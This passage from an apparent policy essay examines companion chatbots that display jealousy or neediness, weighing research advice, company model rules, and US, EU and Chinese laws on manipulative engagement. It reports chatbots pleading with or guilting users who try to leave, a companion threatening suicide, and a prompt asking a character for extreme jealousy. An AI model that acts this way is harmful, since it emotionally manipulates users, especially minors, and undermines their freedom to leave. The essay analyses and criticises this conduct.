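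Chen and Hiniker's third recommendation is to model healthy human relationships, in which partners leave each other room for a life outside the relationship and do not end every remark with a question. This is the only recommendation that clearly covers jealousy about a boyfriend or a party dress. It is also the vaguest, because happy couples are sometimes jealous too, and a developer would have to decide how much jealousy is healthy. Chen and Hiniker did not build or test a companion that follows their advice.

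### Friction that does not come from need

Pang and colleagues suggest that companions create some friction, through gentle disagreement, alternative reasoning and reflective questions, to avoid amplifying the user's mood. They want this friction to feel "relational" rather than "institutional", meaning that it should come up naturally in the conversation and not as a warning or a blocked message. One of their participants said that a content filter interrupting an intimate chat was "like having a chaperone suddenly kick down the bedroom door".

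Most of this is compatible with Chen and Hiniker's advice, because a chatbot can disagree with someone without acting as if it needs anything from them. It could tell a user that her friend had a point in their argument, then say goodnight without pressing her to stay. Jealousy would be a poor source of the friction Pang and colleagues have in mind, because it turns the conversation back to the user's relationship with the chatbot, when the aim is to bring in a view from outside it.

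The two sets of advice conflict when a user is very intense. If someone writes that she cannot live without her companion, matching her would mean replying with equal intensity, whereas Pang and colleagues would want a reply that steadies her. A developer could follow both by allowing the companion to be less intimate than the user but never more.

Pang and colleagues also report that after a model update changed a companion's tone, one participant felt as if "my lover had been replaced by a customer service representative wearing his face". A company that suddenly removed jealousy from its chatbots could cause the same distress, even among users who had found the jealousy tiring. The researchers recommend warning users before changes, giving them access to their saved prompts and memories, and providing tools to move a character to a new model.

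### Who should set the level of jealousy

Lai and Cheon suggest giving users direct control over how fast a relationship becomes intimate. An app could offer a similar control for jealousy, with three settings: never, only inside a story, and at any time. On the story setting, a jealous knight could object to a rival prince, but the companion could not complain about the user's real colleagues or the user logging off.

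The app could enforce this by adding a line to the model's prompt and having a second model check each reply before the user sees it. The checker would make mistakes, as even the best model Ren and colleagues tested did when identifying manipulation. It would also have to distinguish a real boyfriend from a fictional rival, which could be difficult when a user talks about both in one evening.

Many users will never open the settings, so they will keep whatever default they are given. "Never" is the better default for jealousy because the mistakes it causes are easier to correct. Users who want jealousy can look for the setting, but those who get it without asking may think it is how the character feels. Some attached users are also reluctant to change a companion at all, like the woman who felt that giving hers a prompt was bullying.

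On apps where users write the characters, creators could choose to make a character jealous, as long as they disclose it in the public description. Keeping jealousy out of all other characters might not lose the company money, since pleading put many people off in the farewell experiments.

### What companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that partly cover displayed need. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. It also should not manipulate users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions, even if a company that builds a product on the model asks it to. A company could therefore not properly instruct a companion app running on Claude to plead with users who are leaving. But role-play that a user has set up does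 not count as dishonesty under the constitution, so a jealous character that a user asked for is a harder case.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a passage to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, about respecting users' ties to other people and not encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The passage would count against a companion that acts resentful when a user spends an evening with friends, but it applies less clearly to one that only expresses doubt that the user loves it.

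These documents state what the companies want, but a model can fail to follow them and users can't enforce them. By contrast, xAI's prompt for Ani asked for extreme jealousy. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended chats. This protects teenagers from possessive characters by keeping them away from all characters, but it changes nothing for adults.

### Laws on disclosure and self-harm

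Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

New York's first companion law requires little more than disclosure and crisis referrals. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). They must also detect expressions of self-harm and refer the user to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

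California's SB 243 adds protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content and prompting them to take breaks (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). From July 2027, companies must also report each year on how they handle suicidal users (Mondaq, *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*). A companion that pleads with users whenever they say goodbye could still comply with both California's and New York's laws.

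California went further in September 2026. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbot developers in California will have to publish annual assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits. An auditor could treat guilt-inducing goodbyes as one of those risks, but audits will change this behaviour only if the audit standard covers it.

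### Laws that name distress at a goodbye

Washington and Oregon were the first to regulate displayed need more directly. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) calls their laws a "next generation" that extends to design and engagement. While Washington was debating its bill, Alexis Hiniker, who co-wrote the study of young adults described above, told Government Technology that her main concerns were "building emotional dependence and getting users to stay as long as possible".

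Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. They also include asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them. This might cover a companion that starts quarrels and then charges for the messages needed to make up.

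Washington's wording on distress applies only when someone is leaving, so it does not cover a companion that acts hurt about a boyfriend mid-conversation. Other parts of the list might, since they require companies to prevent chatbots from acting as a minor's romantic partner at all and from producing messages designed to isolate a minor from friends and family.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a rule about goodbyes similar to Washington's, but it also covers any attempt to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". This wording fits a reply such as "You're just going to leave?" better than Washington's does, because the reply accuses the user without claiming that the chatbot feels anything.

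Oregon's law also covers statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", whether or not the user is leaving. This seems to include the question the Maoxiang companion kept asking. But the law lists such statements as examples of what would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human, so a company could argue that a clingy line from an obviously artificial character would not mislead anyone.

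Colorado's law, which takes effect in 2027, avoids that problem by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots giving minors a response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Tobey and colleagues report that the attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 on how to judge those measures, including whether a company tests and monitors its chatbot and fixes what it finds. A farewell audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues would be one obvious test.

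New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes furthest. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it "experiences human emotions" or make "emotional appeals". It also may not use personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would remove most of the material for simulated jealousy, since the chatbot could not, for example, bring up a boy the user had mentioned last week.

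The same New York law bars a chatbot from implying that it has a personal relationship with a minor, so even a calm and undemanding AI friend is unlawful for minors. The law therefore prohibits much more than it would need to if its only aim were to stop chatbots from pleading.

| Law | In force from | Who is protected | Wording closest to displayed need | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | 5 November 2025 | All users | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
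| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | None | Private lawsuits |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" | Consumer Protection Act, including private lawsuits |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | "emotional dependence on the user" | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
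| New York's second law | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company has not checked | "emotional appeals" | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

The laws also differ on which products they cover. Oregon's law covers only systems that are designed to simulate a relationship, remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue. ChatGPT might fall outside that definition even when someone uses it as a boyfriend. New York's second law covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow business tools.

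### "Please don't leave, I need you!"

If a user types "I think I'll log off now" in February 2027 and the companion replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!", whether that reply is lawful depends on the state and on what the company knows about the user's age.

Washington's new law does not forbid a companion chatbot from replying "I need you" to an adult. The company must tell the user that the companion is an AI and prevent it from claiming to be human, but "I need you" is not such a claim. New York's law prohibits this kind of emotional appeal unless the company has properly checked that the user is an adult, so an adult there can lose that protection by proving her age.

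If the user is a 15-year-old in Washington and the company knows her age, the reply fits the law's description of a display of distress prompted by a user's wish to leave. The company could still argue that it took the reasonable measures the law requires, since even a good filter might miss one plea. If she said she was 19 and the app is meant for adults, Washington's rule does not apply. Oregon's might, if she had given the company reason to believe she was younger, perhaps by mentioning her ninth-grade homework.

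In New York, the company could not rely on her claim to be 19, because it may take a user's word about age only when she says she is a minor. Without a proper age check, the reply would be unlawful, and the ban on such features has no exception for companies that took reasonable measures. If a proper check had wrongly identified her as an adult, the company would probably not have broken the law.

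These are readings of the texts, which no court has yet applied. Older consumer protection laws may also cover adults. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. One allegation is that ChatGPT fosters dangerous emotional dependencies, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). If the states win on that point, companies would have a reason to stop their chatbots from pleading with users of any age.

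### Europe and China

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator would have trouble applying this to an ordinary needy goodbye, because keeping someone in a chat for a moment longer falls far short of significant harm. The case would be stronger against a companion that kept pleading for months with a user who was cutting off her friends. It might also be stronger against a companion that threatened suicide, but the regulator would still have to show that the technique was purposeful, which it might not be if the line came from another user's character description.

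China's internet regulator published draft measures on humanlike AI services in late 2025. The measures Lai and Cheon list are disclosure that the service is an AI, reminders about time spent, and security assessments for larger providers. None of these would stop a chatbot from sending a jealous message. The draft also barred companion services from obstructing users of any age who want to leave. That comes close to Chen and Hiniker's first recommendation, but a regulator would have to decide whether a sad remark counts as obstruction or whether only a refusal to close the chat does.

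### Adults who want a jealous character

Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* reports that Virginia's senate has passed a bill to curb emotional dependence among all users, including adults, but the legislature carried it over to 2027. An obvious objection is that adults may want a jealous companion. They can buy novels about possessive lovers, and it is hard to see why the state should stop them from talking to a chatbot that acts like one. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes chatbot laws as trying to settle "the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship", which many adults would rather decide for themselves.

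Some users have good reasons for choosing a jealous companion. One woman who modelled hers on a jealous ex-boyfriend thought the relationship had helped her, and Pang and colleagues warn against treating people like her as patients. A law that banned all jealous dialogue would have ruled out the character she started with.

But choosing a character is not the same as agreeing to everything it later does. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide had chosen a character who seemed to be a gentleman. Users must also be able to withdraw consent, and a character that pleads when they say goodbye puts pressure on that decision. This is a good reason to treat leaving differently. A character could be as jealous as users like within a story, but it should not try to stop them from closing the app or deleting their accounts.

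Some people would enjoy being begged to stay, and this rule would disappoint them unless they could switch the begging on in advance. An adult who does that in a calm moment has made a much clearer choice than one who chose a "possessive boyfriend" character late at night. The setting would need to be as easy to turn off as to turn on, and the companion should not influence the user's decision.

The evidence that displayed neediness harms adults is still limited, which favours turning it off by default over banning it. People who like jealousy can turn it on in a menu in a few seconds, and others don't have to argue with a chatbot when they want to go to bed.
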